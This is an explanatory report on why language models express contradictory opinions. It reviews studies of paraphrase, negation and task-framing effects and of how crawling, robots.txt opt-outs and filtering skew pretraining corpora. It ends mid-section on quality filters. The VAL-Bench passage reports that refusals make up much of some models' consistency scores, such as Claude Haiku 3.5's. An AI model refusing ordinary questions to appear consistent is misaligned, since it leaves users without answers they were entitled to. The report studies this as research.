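# Why language models express contradictory opinions, and how imbalance in pretraining data shapes them

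## Pretraining data, context and what counts as a contradictory opinion

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, which people ask political, moral and historical questions as well as practical ones. A model can support a position in one conversation and oppose it in another, even when the question is the same.

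*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh et al., 2026) records a case of this with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers asked whether demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread from Tunisia across the Arab world from late 2010. GPT-5 answered yes and called democratic aspirations the primary driver. When the researchers placed a brief counterargument before the question, GPT-5 answered no, saying that democracy was a prominent banner but that corruption, unemployment and police brutality had driven the protests. Both answers mention corruption and unemployment, but they rank the causes differently, and nobody could sincerely hold both rankings at once.

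Reversals like this are common, but far from universal. The same team asked nine models about 24 contested issues, first as a plain question, then in up to four other ways: with an opposing argument, with arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and in the language of a country involved. Of the 216 model-issue pairs, 118 showed the same stance throughout and 98 showed at least one change. Any explanation has to account for both results.

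### From the corpus to an answer

Developers begin by assembling a corpus, a very large collection of documents such as books, news articles, computer code, forum threads and other web pages. Software splits the documents into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and predicts, which are usually words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token from those before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as just a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token xᵢ based on the tokens before it.

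Pretraining does not require documents to agree with each other. A corpus may contain a landlords' newsletter and a tenants' union leaflet that disagree about the same by-law, and the model does well by predicting both accurately.

A base model continues documents, and a document that opens with a question may not continue with a helpful answer. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on example answers and on judgements about which answers are better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result in terms of personas, the characters and types of speaker that a model has learned to imitate from text. In this account, pretraining teaches the model many personas, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is.

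Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model. The context changes from one conversation to the next. It is all the text available to the model when it answers, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. The model uses the context to compute probabilities for the next token. The software then samples a token from those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. So unless the provider has changed the model version, two conversations can differ only because of their contexts and random sampling.

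### Four pairs of answers about rent control

A stance is the side a text takes on a stated issue, as judged by a human reader or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). A contradiction is a pair of answers from the same model that one speaker could not sincerely hold at the same time.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her city should adopt rent control, a legal cap on what landlords may charge, and mentions that her own rent has just gone up. The chatbot recommends it because tenants need protection. The same evening, a man asks the same question about the same city and mentions that he lets out two flats. The chatbot recommends against rent control because it would discourage building. The chatbot gives each answer as its own assessment, so the two answers contradict each other, and the conversations differ only in what each person said about themselves.

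Now suppose the woman presses the button that regenerates the reply, and the new reply opposes the cap. The two texts clash as badly as before, but the context is the same. Perhaps the model gives a 70 percent probability to answers in favour and 30 percent to answers against, and the software happened to pick an answer against. This is random variation between samples. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates it with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to "think of" an object will name one when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one.

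Researchers can remove this kind of variation with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, or average over it by asking many times. The Arab Spring example from Alali and colleagues holds up fairly well, even though they sampled with a good deal of randomness. GPT-5 answered yes to all three wordings of the plain question, so that yes is unlikely to be due to chance.

A change of emphasis is harder to distinguish from a contradiction. The chatbot might give the woman three paragraphs on families forced out of their neighbourhoods and a line about housing supply, give the landlord the reverse, and recommend nothing to either. An honest economist could write both replies without contradicting herself. A shift from a definite stance to a neutral one need not be a contradiction either, and small differences in phrasing can cause it. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*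 (2026) found that the models it tested took almost no stance when asked to map out the range of existing opinions. Several took more of a stance in response to a confident claim by the user than to a polite invitation to give their view.

How a study treats neutral answers can change how consistent a model appears. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models for their stance on politicians' social media posts, using five multiple-choice wordings for each post. Post-training mainly made Google's Gemma-3-12B more neutral, raising the share of neutral answers from 3.1 to 22.1 percent, and made it no more likely to reverse its stance. Agreement across the wordings fell from 60.8 percent in the base model to 49.5 percent after post-training when all answers were counted, but was almost unchanged, at 67.8 and 68.2 percent, when neutral and "not sure" answers were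 removed.

Arguing a side on request can also be mistaken for expressing a contradictory opinion. If the landlord asks for a speech against rent control to read at a council hearing, the speech isn't evidence of what the chatbot would recommend when asked. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Persuasive essays and roles in a play are performative, and so is a reply to "Answer as a landlord would". But a user who only mentions being a landlord hasn't asked for a performance, and if that mention reverses the chatbot's recommendation, the user has no way of knowing.

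Even two sincere answers with opposite labels may be compatible when they answer different questions. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, point out that someone can oppose euthanasia morally but not legally. Similarly, a person can think rent control helps sitting tenants and still vote against it. One remedy is to spell out what each answer commits a speaker to. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of moral questions, asked a model three questions about each scenario, translated the replies into statements of formal logic and checked each pair for conflict.

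This definition is narrower than some others in use. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists many definitions of consistency, some of which conflict. Semantic consistency, for example, requires the same output for any two inputs with the same meaning. A model that answers "support" to one phrasing of a question and "neutral" to another fails that requirement, but it doesn't contradict itself under the definition used here.

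People also contradict themselves. Moore and colleagues gave people and models groups of related questions on controversial American topics and scored how much the answers varied. A complete reversal scores about 0.46. The people averaged 0.29, and the post-trained model Llama 3 averaged 0.19. A model can be more consistent than the average person and still reverse itself on some subjects, since Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

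### What "opinion" means for a language model

In this report, a model's opinion on a topic such as rent control means a pattern in its outputs: which stance its answers take, how often, and in which contexts. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's stated belief as its response y to a question x, drawn from the distribution p(y | x). A shift is the change from that distribution to p(y | x, c), where c is the added context. Researchers can estimate both the distribution and the shift by asking the question enough times, without taking a view on what goes on inside the model.

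Researchers disagree about whether models believe anything, and about where a belief would be located. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no authentic voice. Andreas argues that if the people who wrote a corpus held incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any given proposition, though it may represent the beliefs of a particular author it is imitating. Marks and colleagues are wary of ascribing beliefs to the model but comfortable ascribing them to the Assistant, much as readers ascribe them to a character in a novel. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a behaviourist approach and infers "beliefs" from inputs and outputs alone. If a model reverses its position on rent control, the observable behaviour is the same on all of these views.

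There is also evidence that attributing beliefs to models can help predict their outputs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of its outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the remaining outputs correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

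That result counts against the idea that language models are incoherent by nature. However, it covers only questions with a right answer, and a model could be coherent about kidney disease while changing its opinion on rent control depending on who is asking. Contested questions need their own tests. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to make local claims about such opinions, tied to a particular use and way of asking, rather than global ones.

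### Disputed values and disputed facts

Rent control raises several questions, some of fact and some of value. Whether a cap reduces the number of new flats is a question of fact, even if economists disagree about the size of the effect. Data alone can't settle whether a city should favour current tenants over future ones, because that is a question of value. The Arab Spring question is hard to classify as either, since answering it involves both identifying causes and deciding which one deserves to be called the main one.

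A corpus can be imbalanced on questions of fact and on questions of value. Corpus imbalance is the difference between a viewpoint's share of the corpus and its share in some baseline, such as a population or expert opinion, and people can disagree about which baseline to use. Factual answers can be checked against outside evidence. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. When asked for the current champions, it outputs France, the 2018 winners, because all its training data predates the final. Questions of value have no comparable check, so a model whose answers favour the majority view in its corpus is not mistaken in the same sense.

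### Default slants and context-dependent reversals

Two patterns need explaining. A default slant is the stance a model tends to take when nothing in the context favours a side. A context-dependent reversal is a switch to the opposing stance when something in the context favours it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports an example of a default slant. With no persona assigned, the larger post-trained models mostly scored as left-wing and libertarian on a political questionnaire. The study cautions against reading this as a stable preference in every model.

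Both patterns can appear in one model on one issue. Greece and Türkiye have a long-running dispute over islands in the Aegean Sea. Alali and colleagues found that all nine models they tested sided with Greece when asked directly in English. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, also sided with Greece when asked in Greek, but with Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

The makeup of the pretraining corpus could explain both the slant and the reversal. If most of the text on a dispute favours one side, a model trained to predict that text will lean the same way by default. If the minority view is concentrated in recognisable places, such as Turkish newspapers or tenants' forums, a context that resembles those places will make the minority view the more likely continuation. Alali and colleagues suggest this explanation for the Aegean case, but they did not examine any model's training data, so it remains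 a hypothesis in that case.

Contradictory opinions can have causes other than imbalance in the pretraining data. Post-training can create a slant or hide one. Anthropic, for instance, wants Claude by default not to share its personal opinions on hot-button issues such as abortion, whatever the pretraining data contains. A model may also reverse its opinion because it tends to agree with whoever is prompting it. DictaLM, an Israeli model tested by Osman and colleagues, did not consistently oppose any ruling or opposition party in the five countries they report, which looks more like agreeableness than a set of views.

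The remaining possibility is measurement error. When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to pick an option, one version of GPT-3.5 gave a usable answer to only one of 62 propositions, so forcing a choice may produce much of what these questionnaires record. Classifiers also make mistakes, though Osman and colleagues traced few disagreements to them. They checked 90 assessments of inconsistent answers by hand and found three wrong labels and 22 stances too weak or hedged for a clear label to fit well.

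These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If post-training causes a slant, the base model should lack it. If a model reverses its opinion because it is following the prompt, its answers should match whichever side the user signals, even one that few people have defended in writing. If the contradiction is an artefact of measurement, it should shrink when researchers vary the wording and let models answer freely. If the corpus is the cause, a model's stances should reflect the amount and kind of text on each side, and should change when someone changes that text and retrains the model.

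## Contradictions when the same question is put in a different form

Researchers can change the form of a question without changing its subject by rewording it, adding a "not", offering options to choose from, asking for a longer answer, or placing it inside a writing task. How often a model contradicts itself depends on which change they make, which model they test and how they count contradictions.

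### Forced choices and free answers

Much of the early evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose among two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement, with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had given the test to language models by February 2024. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

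The team then put every proposition to GPT-3.5 and to Mistral 7B, a small French model, using ten nearly identical opening questions. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but they moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

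The answers changed again when the researchers asked the same models to write free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed in most of the written pieces. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. Random variation would normally produce some changes in each direction, so the format probably shifted the answers toward disagreement.

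### Telling noise from a reversal

Some contradictions would appear even if wording had no effect. If a researcher samples one answer to each of two wordings from the model that supports rent control with 70 percent probability, the two answers will differ 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3, doubled because either answer may be the one opposing rent control). Greedy decoding removes this noise, but a wording that lowers the probability of support from 51 to 49 percent then reverses the answer. Röttger and colleagues switched off random sampling, so their counts may include reversals caused by small shifts like this as well as by large ones.

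Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt and calculated the share in favour. To estimate the uncertainty in that share, they drew 1,000 new sets at random from the 30 answers and took the range that covered 95 percent of the resulting shares. They counted the model as having a stance only if this range did not overlap with the range from 45 to 55 percent.

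Suppose 24 of 30 answers to "Should the city cap rents?" are in favour. That is 80 percent, with a range of roughly 63 to 93 percent, so the model has a clear stance. A second wording gets 18 answers in favour, or 60 percent, with a range of about 43 to 77 percent. The model has no clear stance on this wording, and chance could explain the gap of six answers, so the two results don't contradict each other. A third wording gets only 6 answers in favour, with a range of about 7 to 37 percent. The model has clear and opposite stances on the first and third wordings, and sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

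The order of the options might still explain the reversal. If the third wording lists "against" first, the model may favour whichever option comes first. To check, the researcher swaps the options and samples 30 more answers. If about 24 now favour the cap, the order caused the reversal, but if only about 6 do, it didn't. Finally, the researcher gives the same wordings to people. If they reverse themselves about as often as the model does, the model is no less consistent than they are.

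*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) points out that even random answers can pass some of these checks. A consistent model should always give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, but a model that answers by coin toss will also do so half the time. Ceron and colleagues therefore ran the same tests on random answers for comparison.

Their 239 statements came from voting-advice questionnaires, which match voters to parties, in seven European countries. They tested six post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and gave 50 of the statements to six students. They measured agreement between answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the researchers paraphrased the statements, the students scored 0.90, the largest model, Llama 2 70B, scored 0.89, and Mistral 7B scored 0.60. Students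 and models were much less consistent when the researchers negated the statements. A perfectly consistent respondent would score −1, but the students scored −0.69 and no model went below −0.36. The two smallest models were no more consistent than random answers.

Later work has mostly confirmed that larger models answer more consistently when a question is reworded. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reworded a prompt asking models to vote on parliamentary motions. Smaller models occasionally switched sides, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. But when Alali and colleagues reworded their plain questions, every model changed its stance on at least one issue, and Mistral did so on 11 of the 24. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased the English Political Compass Test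 and found that four models' economic scores moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

### The evidence that models are fairly consistent

Moore and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including translations among English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They then compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple choice against free text. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent on all four measures. On paraphrases and related questions, these models were at least as consistent as the 165 people in the study. Most models were somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice, but Llama 2 was less consistent in multiple choice.

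Much of the disagreement between Moore's team and Röttger and colleagues arises because they tested different models. The earlier paraphrase results come from Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, while Moore's team worked mainly with larger models. Ceron and colleagues' results fit both studies, since their 7-billion-parameter models were unstable and their 70-billion-parameter model was as consistent as people when questions were paraphrased.

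The topics differed too. Moore's team included uncontroversial subjects such as Thanksgiving and national parks, and Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on these as on controversial ones. But the comparison with people used only controversial American topics, so easy subjects cannot explain that result. The Political Compass propositions may be harder to answer consistently. Many are sweeping slogans, and the contradictions Röttger's team found were concentrated in a subset of the propositions.

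The two teams also measured inconsistency differently. Röttger's team counted a proposition as contradictory if any of ten wordings produced an opposing answer. If each wording had a one-in-twenty chance of reversing the answer, about 40 percent of propositions would show at least one contradiction. Moore's team measured how far the model's probabilities for the options moved on average. A shift in support from 51 to 49 percent can count as a full contradiction on the first measure but barely changes the second.

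The second measure can also mislead, because a model that gives each option about half the probability on every question will look highly consistent without favouring either side. This may be why Moore's team found base models more consistent than post-trained ones, while Ceron and colleagues could get no reliable answers from base models at all. The measure also somewhat understates people's consistency, because the researchers could read a model's probabilities but had only a single answer from each person. Someone who was wavering could therefore register as having completely reversed their view.

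The evidence favours Moore and colleagues for larger models and simple rewording. Models' general leanings are even steadier than their answers to individual questions. In the parliamentary study, the models' overall political positions stayed the same across all the rewordings, even where individual votes changed. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on a range of questionnaires.

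### Adding a "not"

Models that answer consistently when a question is paraphrased can still contradict themselves when it is negated. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each with a proposal that the people involved should or should not take some action, and sampled 30 answers to each version. Four small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, agreed with the "should" version 24 percent of the time and rejected the "should not" version 77 percent of the time. If rejecting the "should not" version counts as supporting the action, support was 53 percentage points higher with that wording.

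The raw answers suggest a simpler explanation than the small models holding two opposing moral positions. The models agreed with "should" 24 percent of the time and with "should not" 23 percent of the time, so they gave almost the same answers to opposite statements. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a similar audit, attributes this pattern to models ignoring the "not" in sentences such as "They should NOT rob the store". A general tendency to answer "disagree" would produce the same pattern.

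The scoring also exaggerates the effect. Someone can reject "They should not do it" because the action is allowed, or because they don't want to give a verdict. Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of the responses and found that the agree-or-disagree score had overcounted real endorsements by 38 percent. In 13 percent of the responses, the reasoning contradicted the model's own verdict. Commercial models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were mostly more consistent, but their answers still shifted with the framing. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57 percent less sensitive to framing than the version that does not.

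Alali and colleagues reversed their questions, for example by asking whether men should have more rights than women instead of the same rights. The model's stance changed in 27 of 216 cases. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's stances never changed, while Mistral's changed on eight issues.

### Prompts that assume an answer

A question can also assume that one side is right. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 114,745 pairs of such prompts, built from Wikipedia sections on criticism and scandals. Each prompt begins "Explain why", and the two prompts in a pair assume opposite views. In one pair, the model is asked to explain why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and then why it believes they are necessary and even beneficial. One model answered that sweatshops "trap workers in a cycle of exploitation" and also that they are "a crucial stepping stone out of extreme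 poverty".

Another language model judges each pair of replies on a scale from −2, complete disagreement, to 2, complete agreement. Two replies agree if they express the same view, so a model scores well by rejecting the assumption in one of the prompts. Two neutral replies also count as consistent. If the model refuses one prompt, the pair scores 0, and if it refuses both, the pair scores 2. The judge scores replies that cite a lack of information like any others. The final score is (average + 2) × 100/4, so a model that always contradicts itself gets 0, one that always refuses exactly one prompt gets 50, and one that refuses everything gets 100.

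| Model | Consistency score | Refused one prompt | Refused both | Pleaded lack of information on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 57.4 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 chat | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
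| GLM-4.5-Air, base model | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to refusals. Under their scoring rules, refusals contribute about 30 of Claude Haiku 3.5's 68.8 points, but its average on the pairs where it refused neither prompt works out to about 71. So refusals alone can't explain its lead over GPT-4o. Its claims of having too little information may explain part of the rest. Qwen3 scored well above GPT-4o but rarely refused or claimed to have too little information, so a model can be more consistent and still answer the question.

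On pairs written to be fully consistent, the judge gave an average score of 81.5 where human readers gave 99, so a score of 68 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. A low score may also come from the model arguing a side on request, since "Explain why you believe" can be read that way. Similarly, the base model probably scores low because a document that opens by asking for reasons in favour of something usually goes on to give them.

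### Longer answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared language models' one-line choices with their longer arguments. They tested base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to values such as honesty and courage, and silence to values such as privacy and independence.

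For the short answers, the model only picked an action. The researchers treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and updated the rating of every value on the winning and losing sides, using a method designed to rank players of team video games. For the long answers, they told the model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it favoured most. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher. This produced ratings for up to 301 values at each answer length.

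The ratings from short and long answers correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the match modestly. Part of the gap may come from the method, since choosing an action and ordering a list of arguments are different tasks. But ratings also differed between lists of different lengths, which the researchers scored in the same way. Ratings from the 10- and 20-argument lists were closer to each other than to those from the 5-argument lists. Agreement was lower on 63 survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation than on the everyday dilemmas.

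These results come from small models and lack a human baseline. A weak correlation between two lists of values also doesn't by itself show a contradiction. A model could rank honesty first in one list and third in the other, yet recommend both times that Emma disclose her condition.

### Choices made in the course of a task

A model may also endorse a general principle and then choose against it in a particular case. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows terms from economics to distinguish a model's stated preferences, which it gives in reply to general questions, from its revealed preferences, which researchers infer from its choices in concrete scenarios. Several studies reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found gaps between what models say they value and what they choose.

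*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether models' choices change with the task. The researchers asked five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two options, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. They asked each question either on its own or as part of a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated every comparison 20 times in each setting. This experiment and a second one produced more than 1.2 million choices in total.

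They then checked whether the country choices differed between each pair of settings. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was statistically significant in 22 of 60 tests, or 37 percent. Paraphrasing the question produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests, or 10 percent. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, did so in 8 of 150, or 5 percent, which is about what chance alone would produce at the 5 percent significance threshold. Changing the writing task therefore had a larger effect than rewording the question.

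More capable models were not less prone to this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with differences in 33 of 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with differences in 15. A model can therefore answer consistently when a question is reworded and still change its choices when a user asks for a blog post.

In the second experiment, models chose between outcomes such as preventing deaths, receiving money and protecting an AI system from modification. The overall order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but some individual rankings reversed. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog setting and for none in the other three settings. The amount of money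 that models treated as equal to a human life also varied, with the highest figure typically 1.9 times the lowest.

Some of these shifts may occur because the model is writing in the user's voice. In a vlog script, for example, it might choose what it expects that user to say. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's own preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user wants. Still, nobody had asked the model to take a particular side, and someone who requests a news article has no reason to expect different judgements from those in a school essay.

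Pretraining data could explain this pattern, as it might explain the Aegean case, because Reddit users and journalists tend to express different values. Trhlik and colleagues suspect pretraining because the effect appears in models from developers in three countries. Ceron and colleagues suggest that similar pretraining data may explain why models lean the same way, and *Alignment Revisited* predicts that models will pick up inconsistencies from human writing. But none of these studies compared a model's answers with its training text or retrained a model on a different mixture. Developers in different countries may also use similar post-training methods, which could produce the same pattern. A model that misses the word "not" would also contradict itself, even if every writer in its corpus agreed.

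## How a training corpus comes to favour some viewpoints

The balance of pages for and against a policy such as rent control in a training corpus results from a series of small choices rather than one deliberate decision. People publish some opinions and keep others to themselves. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, reaches only some of what they publish, and some site owners block it. The developer then discards most of the collected text and may repeat part of the rest.

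A step in building the corpus changes the balance between two sides only if one side loses a larger fraction of its text than the other. If a step keeps a fraction k₁ of the pages supporting rent control and k₂ of the pages opposing it, it multiplies the ratio of supporting to opposing pages by k₁/k₂. Keeping 10 percent of both sides leaves the ratio unchanged. Keeping 20 percent of the supporting pages and 10 percent of the opposing pages doubles it, and a second step like that doubles it again. Modest differences can therefore compound, or cancel out if a later step favours the other side.

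### Who writes and what a crawler reaches

The people who write the most widely used training text differ from the general public, according to research reviewed in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). A small number of editors write most of Wikipedia, and few of them are women or people from rural areas. Another common source is OpenWebText, a public copy of a dataset that OpenAI made from pages linked in popular Reddit posts. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit users were male, 59 percent were aged 18 to 29, and 43 percent were liberal, compared with 19 percent who were conservative. One percent of the web domains in OpenWebText supply 75 percent of its documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supply the most.

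Most training text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived web pages since 2008. Its April 2026 crawl holds 2.19 billion pages from 35.4 million registered domains (Common Crawl, 2026), which is only part of the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that three months of crawls had recorded 13.4 percent of registered German domains and 23.7 percent of Slovak ones. Unused domains account for only some of those missed, since 78 percent of a random sample of Slovak domains responded when Lawenda tried them. Popular sites also supply less text than their popularity would suggest. Common Crawl says this is because its crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and avoids overloading their servers.

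Common Crawl's separate news archive favours outlets that maintain news feeds and site maps, because its software uses these to find articles. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) processed the whole archive, about 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026. About 37 percent of the articles are in English, and 22 percent come from American outlets.

The archive also complicates the Aegean example, in which all nine models sided with Greece when asked in English. It contains 38.7 million articles from Turkish outlets and 21.2 million from Greek outlets, so if each country's press took its own side, a simple count would predict a default slant towards Türkiye. English-language coverage may matter more than the total, or the slant may come from somewhere else.

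### How much of the text is English

English's share of the web depends on what researchers count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts it at 49.5 percent of websites. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40 percent of Common Crawl's documents passed its test for English. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that 28.2 percent of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl text from before 2023 passed an English filter.

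Many developers then remove the other languages. FineWeb, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl, keeps only documents identified as English. An argument that appears mainly in Turkish newspapers would almost disappear at this step, no matter how many people in Türkiye accept it.

Pages written in English can also be left out. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested four programs that developers use to detect English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages or repeated their text in translation. Others were in English but contained names of people, places and products that the software misidentified as another language.

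### Sites that bar AI crawlers

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask all or some crawlers to stay away from all or part of a site. The number of sites asking this of AI companies' crawlers has grown quickly since August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow such requests.

Reputable news sites are far more likely than misinformation sites to use robots.txt to bar AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, took their lists of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates the accuracy and political leaning of mostly English-language outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023.

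By May 2025, 48.3 percent of the reputable sites and 3.1 percent of the misinformation sites barred Common Crawl's crawler. Suppose that every site publishes the same amount of text and that the crawler obeys these bans. A new crawl would then collect 51.7 percent of the reputable sites' text and 96.9 percent of the misinformation sites' text. If the reputable sites had supplied 90 percent of this news before, their share would fall to 83 percent, and the misinformation sites' share would rise from 10 to 17 percent.

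The actual change in the mix is harder to establish. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb and reports that the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. The blocking of Common Crawl would produce a fall of roughly that size if it affected all reputable outlets' text equally. However, the match could be a coincidence, since the crawl's selection of sites may have changed for other reasons, and the paper does not claim that blocking caused the fall.

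Blocking also varies with political leaning. In the same study, 58.0 percent of politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Over the five years, the share of FineWeb text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent by one of the study's measures. The study gives larger increases elsewhere, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

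Several things weaken the link between a robots.txt file and the contents of a corpus:

- Some sites refuse crawlers directly, by returning an error when one asks for a page. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites did this to ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. For that crawler, the gap in robots.txt files overstates the gap in access.
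- Old copies survive. More than 20 percent of the tokens that an educational subset of FineWeb had collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those same pages. Blocking therefore affects text about recent events most.
- Publishers make exceptions for companies that pay. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde admit OpenAI's crawlers and bar others, so two developers who crawl the same web can end up with different newspapers.
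- The owner may not have made the choice. Lawenda found that default settings of website platforms and hosting companies account for 78 percent of Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of Slovak ones, though only 15 to 20 percent in Poland, Hungary and Germany.

Few sites opt out. Lawenda reports rates from 0.70 percent of reachable sites in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. But opt-outs are much more common among the sites that supply the most text. An earlier audit by Longpre and colleagues, which Lawenda cites, found restrictions on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens and on 3.4 percent of a random sample.

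A developer can also respect opt-outs retroactively. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, explains that the model's developers removed text from older crawls if the site now bars AI crawlers, and that they lost more tokens in English than in other languages. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that models perform about as well when trained only on permitted text, at least at the sizes a university can afford. That result concerns general performance, and the balance of opinion in a corpus could change without affecting the model's test scores.

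### How a quality filter scores a page

Much of the text a crawler collects is menus, advertising, product codes and spam. Developers remove it with filters, which can discard far more text than opt-outs do. Some filters are simple rules, such as requiring a page to contain at least two common English words like "the" and "that". Others are classifiers that score each page for quality.

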